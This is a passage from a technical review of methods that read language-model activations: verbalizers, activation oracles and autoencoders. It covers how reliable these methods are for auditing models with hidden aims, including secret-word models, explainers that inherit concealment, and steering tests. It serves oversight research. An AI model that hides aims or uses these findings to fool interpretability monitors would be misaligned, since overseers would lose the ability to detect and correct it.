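Bazzani and Mossing added a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, to the training. It read the text before the activation, four sampled continuations and a group of descriptions, and scored each description from 1 to 9 for accuracy. A score of $s$ changed the reward by $\beta(s-5)/4$, so a 5 had no effect. They set $\beta$ so that the judge accounted for about half of the differences in reward between descriptions.

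Penalising false claims throughout training made the verbalizer vague. One text announced a Korean-language event whose winner would receive Cornell gift cards. The normal verbalizer placed the event at Loyola Chicago and mentioned a UC Berkeley student group, both of which were wrong. The verbalizer trained for accuracy described an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting", which is true but would give an auditor less information.

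The researchers therefore used the judge only for 50 extra training steps after 500 ordinary ones. The verbalizer's claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and its descriptions only slightly vaguer. It also became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had injected into the target model, but they found no other clear loss.

The judge's instructions limit how much this training can improve claims about aims. Claims that the judge can't check, including those about the model's inner state, don't affect the reward. The verbalizer might become more careful about such claims as a side effect of learning to be careful about the text, but the reward doesn't directly encourage it.

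### Why longer training can hurt

Bazzani and Mossing also followed 12 training runs, covering four versions of the method, on a range of tests. Scores on every test improved greatly in the first 100 steps. After that, the verbalizers kept getting better at revealing injected concepts and words that models had learned to conceal. They got worse at identifying when a book was written and at naming the technique that the target model had used to solve a maths problem, even though the reconstruction reward was still rising. They hardly changed at guessing the age of a blog's author or telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

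Bazzani and Mossing suggest that where the scores kept rising, the verbalizer may still have been learning to report information that the reward favours. Where the scores stayed flat, they suggest that the activation may hold little more to report. For example, an activation might encode the answer a model is about to give but not the answer it would have given without the hint.

Where the scores fell, the activations may still contain the information, but it may not help with reconstruction. Descriptions in these runs were limited to 150 tokens, so a phrase that slightly improves the reconstruction can displace one that would matter more to an auditor. For the same reason, the descriptions could stop mentioning an aim that has little effect on an activation's overall direction, even as the FVE improves.

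## Is an explanation read from the activation or guessed?

Suppose a target model reads a message from someone planning a week in Lisbon, and a decoder reports that the target "believes the user is going to Portugal". The decoder may have found that belief in the activation. Or it may have worked out from the activation that the text mentions Lisbon, then used its own knowledge of where Lisbon is to infer that the user is going to Portugal. Recovering the input text from an activation is called *text inversion*.

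A decoder that takes this shortcut is much like the human simulator described earlier, and could miss a concealed aim for the same reason.

The target model computes an activation from the text and its own weights. A good enough reader could therefore learn anything the activation contains about the text by reading the text itself. The activation can also contain information stored in the weights, or the result of processing that the reader can't easily repeat. Denamganaï similarly argues that, in oversight, a monitor that reads activations can outperform one that reads the transcript, but only on claims that the transcript doesn't settle.

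### Scoring well from the text alone

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, checked whether a common test of these methods can be passed without activations. The test covers six kinds of fact, such as which currency a country uses. For example, the target model reads a text that mentions the United States, and the explainer has to answer "dollar" from the activations. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the same model the text and the question, but no activations.

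| Average accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| LatentQA decoder | 64% | 61% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

A high score on this test therefore doesn't show that an explainer has learned anything about the target model beyond the text it read.

They then tested whether text inversion could produce such scores. They trained a separate copy of Llama to rebuild a text from its activations at layer 15, and had an ordinary copy answer the questions from the rebuilt text. The ordinary copy averaged 64%, the same as the decoder. This shows that the activations preserve enough of the text to answer the questions, but it doesn't show that the decoder itself rebuilds the text.

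### Facts that only the target model knows

A better test uses facts that are in the target's weights but not in the text or the explainer. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues built one called PersonaQA. They fine-tuned target models on biographies of invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game. The explainer, which never saw the biographies, had to answer questions about a person from the target's activations.

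In the first version, the details fit the person's name. The LatentQA decoder named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for a model that had only the text. But a name like Maria Silva already suggests a few countries, and the researchers think the decoder did better partly because it had learned to give short answers, since they counted only the first 20 tokens. When they shuffled the details among the people, so that names no longer helped, the decoder's accuracy fell to 3%. In a third version, with made-up countries and foods, it scored zero on all six questions.

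In a reversed experiment, the explainer was fine-tuned on the made-up biographies. Its accuracy over the six questions averaged 24% when the target had also been trained on the biographies and 27% when it had not. An explainer that faithfully reported only what was in the target's activations should have had no information about these people to report in the second case.

However, the explainer does not fully account for the low scores. A probe trained on the informed target's activations averaged only 25%, so the facts may have been hard to find in them by any method. In this version, each question had at most ten possible answers, so an explainer that had learned the list could score 10% or more by guessing.

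Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with activation oracles. The original dataset wasn't public, so they built their own shuffled version with 100 people. The target model read "My name is" followed by a name, and the oracle answered questions such as what the person's favourite food was. As in their other tests, they had not trained the oracle on activations from the fine-tuned model. Accuracy was about 14% on the three open models, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy, and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5.

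Many of the possible answers applied to only three to five of the 100 people, so guessing would be right roughly 3% to 5% of the time. The oracles clearly got some information from the activations. But it is hard to tell how much they missed, because three to five examples are too few to train a probe that would show what the activations contain. The target models' own knowledge was also brittle, since they answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance when asked the same questions in yes/no form. The activations at a name may not represent the person's favourite food very well.

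The Haiku figure isn't fairly comparable with the others, because the Haiku oracle used a different training procedure and Haiku may have learned the biographies differently. The variety of training data doesn't explain the higher score, since all versions of the Haiku oracle did about equally well.

### Controls for guessing

The simplest control is a *transcript-only baseline*, the score of a judge who reads the target model's text but not its activations. If a judge who also sees the explainer's output scores no higher, the output added nothing useful. The judge has to be a good reader, because a weak baseline makes the activations look more informative than they are.

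Researchers can also keep the question the same and remove the activation. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, by Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), uses a game in which this control needs no experiment. There are twenty versions of each target model, and each gives hints about a different secret word without ever writing it. The oracle has to name the word. Without activations, the oracle's input would be the same for all twenty versions. If it answered word $w$ with probability $p(w)$, its average accuracy would be

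$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{w} p(w) \le \frac{1}{20}.$$

The oracles did much better than 5%, so they must have used the activations.

Outside such a game, researchers can swap in an activation from a different text. If the answer doesn't change, the explainer probably wasn't using the activation. If it does change, the explainer might still only be recovering the new text from the activation and answering from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues suggest using inputs that the target and the explainer would answer differently. If the explainer gives its own answer without the activations and the target's answer with them, it is probably reading the target's knowledge.

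The question can also suggest the answer. "Is the model trying to please its grader?" contains the idea that the developer wants to find, and "What is the secret word in this text?" implies that there is one. When the oracles in the secret-word game were wrong, they often gave a word from the question, such as "secret". Karvonen and colleagues used a more neutral question when they looked for the effects of fine-tuning, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" The verbalizer in a natural language autoencoder receives no question about the text, so no question can suggest an answer to it.

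Some wordings of a neutral question can happen to work better than others. For each of their tests on models with secrets, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions and reported the result for the better one, which they chose using a separate set of prompts. A developer looking for an unknown aim can't choose a question this way, so it is safer to try many wordings and check whether the answer stays the same.

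### Do activations add anything to the transcript?

Bazzani and Mossing found a case where descriptions of activations were more useful than the text. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. The model answered either from the text or from an autoencoder's descriptions of four to eight activations at random points in the text. They tried 32 wordings of each question, and for almost every wording Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions.

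*Latent knowledge* is knowledge that a model has but can't or won't state when asked. For example, predicting the next word of an essay is easier if you know the writer's native language, so it makes sense for a model to represent that information, but ordinary chat training gives it little practice at stating it.

But the descriptions come from a trained copy of Qwen, and training could have made that copy better at commenting on any text it recovers. To rule this out, researchers could train another copy to write similar descriptions directly from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone than Qwen was with the descriptions. The activations helped Qwen, a weaker model, interpret the text, but a developer with a stronger model could have used the text alone.

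The same researchers also tested for information that isn't stated in the text. They gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to each correct answer, then one with the square next to a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square to see whether its answer changed. A judge had to predict the result from a description of the activation at that square. An earlier version of the test was about whether the squares marked correct answers, which a reader can check in the text. Longer training and changes to the autoencoder barely affected scores on the new version.

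Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran a much larger test of claims about causes. They had an AI agent look for odd behaviour in a target model's replies, mostly to real users' messages, and then edit the prompts to find out what caused it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 replies, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the agent renamed the two parameters to `a` and `b` and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 replies. The name `max` had apparently led the model to treat that number as the upper limit.

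The test used claims, drawn from these experiments, that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. It included only clear cases, where the measured change was at least 50 points or at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the probability that each claim was true, using either the transcript alone or the transcript and up to five uses of one tool: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

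None of the tools helped distinguish true claims from false ones. The measure was *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the tools changed AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and settings, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. Results were similar for Qwen3-8B, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

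The tools' output sometimes corrected Opus's prediction, but this was offset by cases where it misled Opus or left out what mattered. The output almost always mentioned both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour. But among claims where the edit did matter, the autoencoder's descriptions included an explicit statement that one caused the other only 0.6% of the time.

The test covers only part of what a developer might ask. The causes were all in the prompt, where a good reader could spot them, unlike many aims a model acquires in training. Opus also couldn't edit the prompt or steer the target, since that would amount to running the experiment, and nobody knows how well anyone could do without running it. Even so, the descriptions could have helped with ordinary causes and didn't, which is a bad sign.

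Karvonen, Ong and colleagues also re-examined four explanations from the original work on natural language autoencoders. One, mentioned earlier, was that a Claude model answered an English message in Russian because of faulty training examples. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five hypotheses. For the Russian answer, Opus 4.1 listed faulty training examples first in 9 of 10 attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in 3 of 10. Across all four cases, the reported cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

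This means that a developer could have reached the same hypotheses without the autoencoder, and that working out which one is right is harder than coming up with them. It doesn't mean that the autoencoder's hypotheses were guesses.

### Reasoning the model doesn't write down

Activations should have a clearer advantage when the model works something out without writing it down. Hu and Greenblatt (2026), in *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, gave open models about 900 competition maths problems and made them answer immediately. They used released autoencoders to describe the activation just before the model answered, and graded whether the description showed how the model had reached its answer.

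Gemma-3-27B got 45 of the 123 easiest problems right. For these, 76% of the descriptions at least hinted at a route to the answer, and 16% looked something like a chain of reasoning. For the 78 problems it got wrong, only 14% of the descriptions contained such a hint, and one looked like a chain of reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B had similar results.

The difference between right and wrong answers could mean that the model reasons more coherently when it succeeds. Guessing would also produce this difference, because it is easier to invent a sensible route to a correct answer than to a wrong one. To see how well guessing could do, Hu and Greenblatt had Claude Sonnet 4.6 make up descriptions from the problem statements, without any activations. A single invented description usually gave a worse reconstruction than the real description did, but the best of ten was as good, so the reconstruction score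 couldn't rule out guessing.

The autoencoders weren't precise enough to settle the matter. In one problem, the researchers varied only the price of a can of soup. For all three models tested, the average activation across these versions was a better guess at each activation than the autoencoder's reconstruction, so the fraction of variance explained was below zero. Gemma's autoencoder picked up some of the differences between versions, but Qwen2.5's apparently picked up none.

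An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B gave the clearest signs of guessing. Given the activations from a problem's text, it reliably wrote excellent reasoning that led to the correct answer, and it did so just as often when the target model had got the problem badly wrong. It seems to have recovered the problem from the activations and solved it itself.

The models may also have done very little reasoning, particularly on problems they got wrong. An honest description would then have contained no method, and would have been graded lower for it.

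### Does an oracle know when it is right?

A developer could tolerate some guesses if they could tell which of the oracle's answers had low confidence. Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of measuring an oracle's confidence in the secret-word game. They tested each method on four oracles built on Qwen and Gemma models, with 6,000 samples per method and oracle (20 secret words × 100 prompts for the target model × 3 questions for the oracle).

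They measured *calibration error* and *AUROC*. Calibration error is the typical gap between confidence and accuracy. It is zero if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels. AUROC here is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than an incorrect one.

| Source of the confidence | Calibration error, lowest to highest oracle | AUROC, lowest to highest oracle |
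|---|---|---|
| Oracle scores each of the 20 candidate words | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of the written answer | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Probability of the label "very high" confidence | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

The oracle's stated confidence did not indicate whether its answer was right. On Gemma-2-9B it was "100" almost every time, and on Qwen3.6-27B it was higher, on average, for wrong answers. In one pair of examples, an oracle claimed 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one. Across 20 sampled answers, however, the agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

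Scoring the candidates also made the oracles more accurate. They chose the right word 53% to 65% of the time, compared with 22% to 43% when they wrote an answer freely. In free text, generic words such as "secret" and "password" compete with the real answer. Limiting the choice to the 20 candidates removes that competition, so the oracles evidently had information that was missing from their written answers.

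When there was no list of candidates, agreement among sampled answers was the most reliable measure. Its calibration depends on how random the sampling is, and five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a good level of randomness.

These scores don't measure whether an answer was read from the activation or guessed. In this game, a guess based on the text is always wrong, because the text never contains the secret word, and such guesses usually got low confidence. But twenty samples could all agree on a false guess about a model's aims.

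A developer looking for an unknown aim has no list of candidates. They could write down the aims they suspect and have the oracle score each one, but the probabilities would add up to 1 even if the real aim weren't on the list.

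## Could a different model do the explaining?

Most of these explainers start as copies of the model they read, so they may inherit its dishonesty. A developer could avoid this by having a different, more trusted model read the target's activations, and premise 3 of the circular argument would then be false. But that model would have to read activations in an unfamiliar format.

### How much better does a model read itself?

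Li and colleagues trained five models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B, using dictionary labels as the answers. The five were Llama-3.1-8B itself, three other Llama models, and Qwen3-8B. For Qwen and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, they also trained a linear map for each layer to convert Llama-3.1-8B's vectors into a form the explaining model can use.

They tested the explainers on 1,550 features not used in training, and a judge rated how well each description matched the dictionary label. They also tested the explainers on full activations from web text, although the training had used only features. These activations have no labels, so the score is the simulator's correlation, described earlier, multiplied by 100.

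| Explainer | Features (judge's rating) | Full activations (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Untrained copy, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

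The target model beat Qwen by six points on features, but scored more than twice as high as Qwen on full activations. On full activations, Qwen did worse than even the nearest-neighbour method, which finds the most similar training feature and repeats its label. Qwen learned its map only from features, and the map may not work well on anything else.

Models closely related to the target did about as well as the target itself. Llama-3-8B's activations are 97% similar to the target's by one measure, and its scores were within a point of the target's in both columns. When Li and colleagues repeated the feature test with Gemma-2-9B as the target, its chat-trained version scored 57.1, compared with 43.5 for Gemma-2-9B itself and 34.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. A developer could therefore use a related model without losing accuracy, but it would probably share any flaw that comes from their common training.

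The 70B model shows how much depends on the format. At first its map started from random numbers, and it did worse than Qwen on both tests. Li and colleagues then trained the map $\Pi_\ell$ in advance to minimise

$$\lVert h^{\mathcal{E}}_{\ell,t} - \Pi_\ell h^{\mathcal{M}}_{\ell,t}\rVert_2,$$

the distance between the explainer's own activation $h^{\mathcal{E}}$ and the converted activation $h^{\mathcal{M}}$ of the target, on the same text. This alignment brought the 70B model close to the target on features and nearly tripled its score on full activations.

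A different model also needs more training examples. With 1,024 features per layer (0.8% of the training set), the target model reached 71% of its final score on the feature test and Qwen reached 35%. This would be a serious disadvantage for questions about goals, where correct answers are scarce.

### Predicting what the target would do

Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the results of patching and deletion experiments on themselves and on each other. A prediction counted as correct only if it was right about both whether the target model's answer would change and what the resulting answer would be.

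| Experiment | Target | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Deleting a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% |

Each model explained itself better than the other model did, but reading activations can't account for most of the difference. In the deletion task, the explainers received only text. In the patching task, a version of Qwen trained without the inserted activation still scored 59.9%, higher than Llama scored with the activation.

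A likely reason is *self-simulation*. A copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself, while Llama has to predict the answer of a model that makes different mistakes. This advantage is of little use to a developer, who can delete the hint and run the target model to see its answer.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues made a similar comparison with the same two models and found that neither had an advantage in predicting its own results. They trained each model on the results of prompt-editing experiments, either its own or the other model's. After training on the other's results, each model predicted them as well as the other model did. One possible reason for the different finding is that these experiments measured how often a behaviour occurred across many full replies, which is much harder to simulate than a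 one-letter answer.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, found that a model's own explanation of its answer helped predict its behaviour more than an explanation from a model of another family that had given the same answer. This was true even when the other model was stronger. But the other models had seen only the inputs and outputs and had not been trained on the behaviour of the model they were explaining, so with training they might have learned some of what they lacked.

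### Is this introspection?

Philosophers say that people have *privileged access* to their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without observing your own behaviour. Li and colleagues use the term to mean that a model trained to explain itself does so more accurately than other models trained to explain it.

A model can report correctly on itself without any such access. For example, after writing a sentence, a model can sometimes identify its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choice is. But when asked for a "crazy" sentence, it tends to report a high temperature whatever the setting is. It is judging by the style of the text, which anyone could do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also cites a finding that models are no better at predicting their own temperature than that of other models.

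*Can LLMs Introspect?* found the same problem in a test that used activations directly. Earlier researchers had labelled sentences according to a model's activations, and the model learned to predict the labels from examples. For labels based on the main patterns of variation in the activations, a simple classifier did at least as well using only the word embeddings, before the model had processed them. The model's success on these labels therefore doesn't show that it can inspect its activations.

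The paper's objection to Li and colleagues is that a copy's advantage "follows from the architecture", because the copy shares the target's format while a different model needs a translation. The paper argues for this reading but doesn't test it.

Improving the translation could test whether the copy's advantage comes only from the shared format. If it does, a good enough translation should remove the advantage, and close relatives should do as well as the target. The results for the other small Llama models fit this prediction. If the copy can also monitor its own states, it should keep some advantage however good the translation is. The aligned 70B model still did much worse than the target on full activations, but a linear map may be too simple to translate everything, so this result doesn't settle the question.

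*Can LLMs Introspect?* reserves the word "introspection" for a model that represents its own states as states, so even a lasting advantage in explaining itself wouldn't show that a model introspects. Its example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation is unusually long, which could be reliable without any self-monitoring. Better evidence would be an internal signal that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing and that the model also uses for other purposes, such as deciding when to hedge. Researchers would also have to check that the signal follows the abnormality and not a cue such as length, for example by altering activations without making them longer.

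An auditor doesn't need to settle most of this dispute, because a copy's descriptions are equally accurate on either reading and equally exposed to any dishonesty the copy inherits. Whether translation can close the gap does matter in practice. If it can, a developer could have an accurate explainer that isn't a copy.

### Translating activations for an outsider

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* comes closest to closing it. It uses a larger *adapter*, a network that turns one activation into a series of vectors for the decoder to read in place of words. Training has two stages:

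1. The adapter learns to convert activations so that an unchanged decoder can reproduce the target's input text up to that token.
2. The adapter and a small set of added weights in the decoder learn to answer questions about the text.

The researchers scored answers by their similarity in meaning to a reference answer. In decoding activations from Llama-3.1-8B, Llama itself scored 0.379, Qwen3-4B scored 0.369 and Qwen3-14B scored 0.388. The researchers describe decoding by the target model and by a different model as "largely comparable" across the models they tested.

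The explaining model can also be much smaller than the target. Qwen3-4B scored 0.377 on activations from Yi-1.5-34B, a model more than eight times its size. This is useful if a developer finds a small model easier to trust than a large one. It also saves compute. One pass through both stages of training took about 14 GPU-hours for a 4-billion-parameter decoder, compared with about 34 for a 12-billion-parameter model decoding itself.

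However, the questions were all about the input text, which was at most 64 tokens long, and the first stage explicitly trains text inversion. The results therefore show that a different model can recover much of the target's input, but not that it can recover what the target inferred from that input or a fact stored only in the target's weights. Each new target and layer also needs its own adapter, trained on the activations of the model under suspicion.

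### Can training on the suspect's activations blind an explainer?

Training on those activations can cause a problem. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) used a version of the secret-word game in which copies of Qwen3-8B each hid one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon". They trained activation oracles on activations from different copies. All the oracles started from the original Qwen3-8B, so none inherited the weights of a copy that hid a word.

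| Source of the oracle's training activations | Named the hidden word |
|---|---|
| The original Qwen3-8B | 94% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% |

These figures are for copies trained only on the word game. When the copies had also learned to refuse requests for the word, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller.

An oracle tended to miss the word hidden in the activations it trained on, though one might expect it to do best on that kind of activation. Given activations from a copy hiding both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on the "leaf" copy gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and an oracle trained on the "moon" copy did the reverse. A probe could still detect the missed word in the oracle's late layers, so the information did reach the oracle. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 did the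 most to restore the answer.

The oracle may have learned to ignore the hidden word because the word left a trace in many of the training activations but was almost never the right answer to a question. A decoder trained to read a model could likewise learn to ignore an aim that affects everything the model does, even if the decoder is a different model. Bersia and Gaintseva tested only one base model and five words, so it isn't clear how general the effect is.

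Their best oracle suggests a compromise: train the explainer on a version of the target from before the suspected problem arose. It would share the target's format but wouldn't have learned to treat the aim as background. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tried this with verbalizers trained on original models. The researchers applied each verbalizer, unchanged, to three copies of its model, each fine-tuned to keep a different secret word. The same input text led to three different answers, so the verbalizers weren't just recovering the text.

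The target must not have changed too much since that version. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reused autoencoders on lightly fine-tuned models, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest one. Months of further training could change the format much more. The method also requires a version that predates the aim, and a developer who doesn't know whether the target has an aim can't be sure which versions qualify.

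### Choosing between accuracy and independence

The choice of explainer depends partly on whether the developer wants leads to investigate or reassurance. A developer can check a lead whichever model wrote the description, so for leads it makes sense to use the most accurate explainer available, which will often be a copy of the model being explained or a closely related one.

For reassurance, independence can matter more than accuracy. Suppose the target has a hidden aim. Let $q$ be the chance that the explainer conceals it, and let $r$ be the chance that the explainer mentions it if it isn't concealing it. If explainers never report an aim that isn't there, a description that mentions no aim has a likelihood ratio of

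$$1-(1-q)\,r.$$

With made-up numbers, a copy with $r = 0.8$ and $q = 0.5$ has a ratio of 0.6, while an outsider with $r = 0.5$ and no tendency to conceal has a ratio of 0.5. The outsider's silence is therefore slightly better evidence that there is no aim, even though it reads activations less well. At these values of $r$, the copy is the better choice only if $q$ is below 0.375. A developer can estimate $r$ by planting aims in test models, but $q$ depends on the dispositions of the model under suspicion.

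## How is a description tested by changing the feature it describes?

A developer can test some descriptions without trusting the model that wrote them. A description of what a feature does implies what should happen when someone strengthens that feature, removes it or replaces it with another. The developer makes the change and checks whether the target model behaves as expected. The test works the same way whether a false description came from a lie, an invention or an honest mistake.

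Šekrst and Geld take their standard for such tests from an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and a "Texas" feature became active before it answered "Austin". A feature that accompanies any mention of Dallas but plays no part in the answer would also have become active. The researchers then suppressed the feature and put one for California in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the "Texas" feature had played no part, the answer should have stayed the same.

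The target's honesty matters much less in this test, because nobody asks the target about itself. To fake a good result, it would have to detect the change, work out what the description predicts and produce matching output. Models sometimes detect injected concepts, but that is only the first step.

### What activates a feature and what the feature does

Most dictionary labels describe only when a feature is active, so a correct label can still mislead a developer about the feature's effects. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on text about business and finance. Amplifying it makes the model write about war. The feature seems to promote phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which a developer couldn't infer from only the text that activates it or only the effect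 of amplifying it.

They compared labels based on a feature's inputs with labels based on its outputs. One kind of output label comes from multiplying the feature's direction $v$ by the matrix $W_U$ that the model uses to turn its last activation into a score for each token:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v).$$

For one kind of label, a language model reads the tokens with the highest and lowest scores and writes the label. For the other kind, the researchers amplify the feature on 32 random prompts and base the label on the tokens whose scores change most.

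To test a label, Gur-Arieh and colleagues steered the target model with the feature, and separately with two random features, at four strengths each. A judge, GPT-4o mini, read the label and the three resulting sets of texts, then tried to pick the set produced with the labelled feature. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. For features from the residual stream of Gemma-2 2B, the judge was right 49.2% of the time with input labels, and 56.5% and 54.9% with the two kinds of output label. Labels that combined input and output information did better still. The researchers call this test "fairly noisy", and even the better labels often failed it.

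Earlier labels for single neurons did worse. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined 300 labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, a small older model, and had itself scored highly. Only 64% of the test texts that fitted a label activated its neuron, and only half of the texts that activated a neuron fitted its label.

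Huang and colleagues tested whether the labels picked out neurons that the model uses. For example, given the prompt "The year after 2023 is", a model should answer "2024". If a neuron represents the year, replacing its value with the value from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". In experiments on units, verb tenses and capital cities, among others, they replaced whole groups of neurons. On most tasks, groups chosen by label had about as much effect as groups chosen at random. Groups chosen because their activity tracked the concept had much more effect, so better choices were available. Part of the problem may be the focus on individual neurons, since they found no task where changing a single neuron was enough.

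Sparse autoencoder features have similar problems. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), researchers steered a model with a feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" and asked for an example of a bird. The model answered "hummingbird" without steering and "American Robin" at all three steering strengths. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares a score used to find task-relevant features with the measured effects of steering. In four models, the score was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effect, and the two had opposite signs for 21% to 50% of feature-task pairs.

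Meng and colleagues scored their trained explainer by its agreement with existing labels, which can't reveal this kind of error. They also ran interventions, such as reversing a feature's direction, but these changed the explainer's input rather than the target's behavior.

### A full protocol

A convincing test needs more than one steered reply that seems to fit the label. The recent literature suggests these steps:

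1. Write the prediction first. It should name the prompts, the expected change and what should stay the same.
2. Make an edit of size zero and confirm that the output doesn't change. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations imperfectly, so swapping in its reconstruction can alter behaviour before anyone touches the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) avoids this by adding only the intended change to the original activation.
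3. Strengthen and weaken the feature at several strengths, including values it takes in ordinary text. Where the description allows it, replace the feature with a related one.
4. Repeat the test with random directions of the same size, and compare the results with what rival descriptions predict.
5. Measure unrelated tasks, and check that the text is still coherent.
6. Give the outputs to a judge who doesn't know the label or which outputs came from steering.

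The first step rules out descriptions that could fit any result. Huang and colleagues ask whether a label such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers question marks. More than 30% of the labels they examined contain the phrase "related to", which a judge can interpret in many ways.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, show why steering at one strength isn't enough to test a description. They steered Qwen3-1.7B with a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer", meaning replies like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". If the label is right, strengthening the feature should not make disclaimers rarer. Without steering, 87.5% of replies to questions about the model's nature contained a disclaimer. At a strength of +500, about a third of the average length of the activations, only 34.4% did, and the model began to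 write like a contemplative philosopher.

Most of those replies were also damaged. The usual detector, which looks for very short replies and repeated words or characters, flagged none of them, but only 12 of 96 were free of repeated phrases and had a normal variety of words, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A feature in Gemma-2-2B also had a label that mentioned disclaimers, but at one negative strength every reply used "we" as the speaker, compared with 5.6% without steering, and the text was about as varied as normal. Each label described its feature's effect over only part of the feature's range.

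The random directions in step 4 show how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features together, 7 of 72 replies contained meaningless placeholders, such as "Tomato Vc. 100+" in a tomato soup recipe. Random directions that disturbed the activations by about as much produced such placeholders in only 6 of 2,400 replies, but the random directions also cut the variety of words by about a third.

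For step 5, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) uses a simple ratio, which it calls *ablation specificity*:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{drop in the targeted output when the feature is removed}}{\text{average change in every other output}}.$$

A ratio near 1 means that removing the feature affected its supposed target no more than it affected everything else. The paper tests this on a toy model with known features. In a language model, someone has to choose which other behaviours to measure.

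### What would a good score look like?

Suppose a developer has descriptions of 50 features. For each feature, a judge reads a set of steered texts and five descriptions, one of them the real one and the others taken from other features. A judge who guesses will be right about 10 times, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{50\times 0.2\times 0.8}\approx 2.8.$$

If the judge gets 10 right, there is no evidence that the descriptions predict what the features do. A few of them might still be good, because a score of 10 is also quite likely when the judge recognises three or four and guesses the rest. The steering may also have been too weak to have a noticeable effect.

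If the judge gets 30 right, guessing is out of the question, since it would do that well less than once in a billion tries. But this doesn't mean that 30 descriptions are good. Suppose the judge recognises a share $s$ of the descriptions and guesses the others. Then

$$s + \frac{1-s}{5} = \frac{30}{50}, \qquad s = 0.5.$$

So about 25 descriptions were informative, and the judge guessed right on about 5 of the other 25. The total doesn't show which descriptions were informative. To check a particular description, the developer has to repeat the test on that feature with new prompts and new alternatives. After the same correction for guessing, Gur-Arieh and colleagues' scores of 49.2% and 56.5% mean that the judge recognised about 24% and 35% of the labels.

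The score also depends on the alternative descriptions the judge is given. A judge can easily tell "pleasing the grader" from "gardening", but this wouldn't show that "pleasing the grader" is a better description than "pleasing the user" or "text about exams". The alternatives should include the descriptions that the developer would otherwise believe.

### Steering with an edited description

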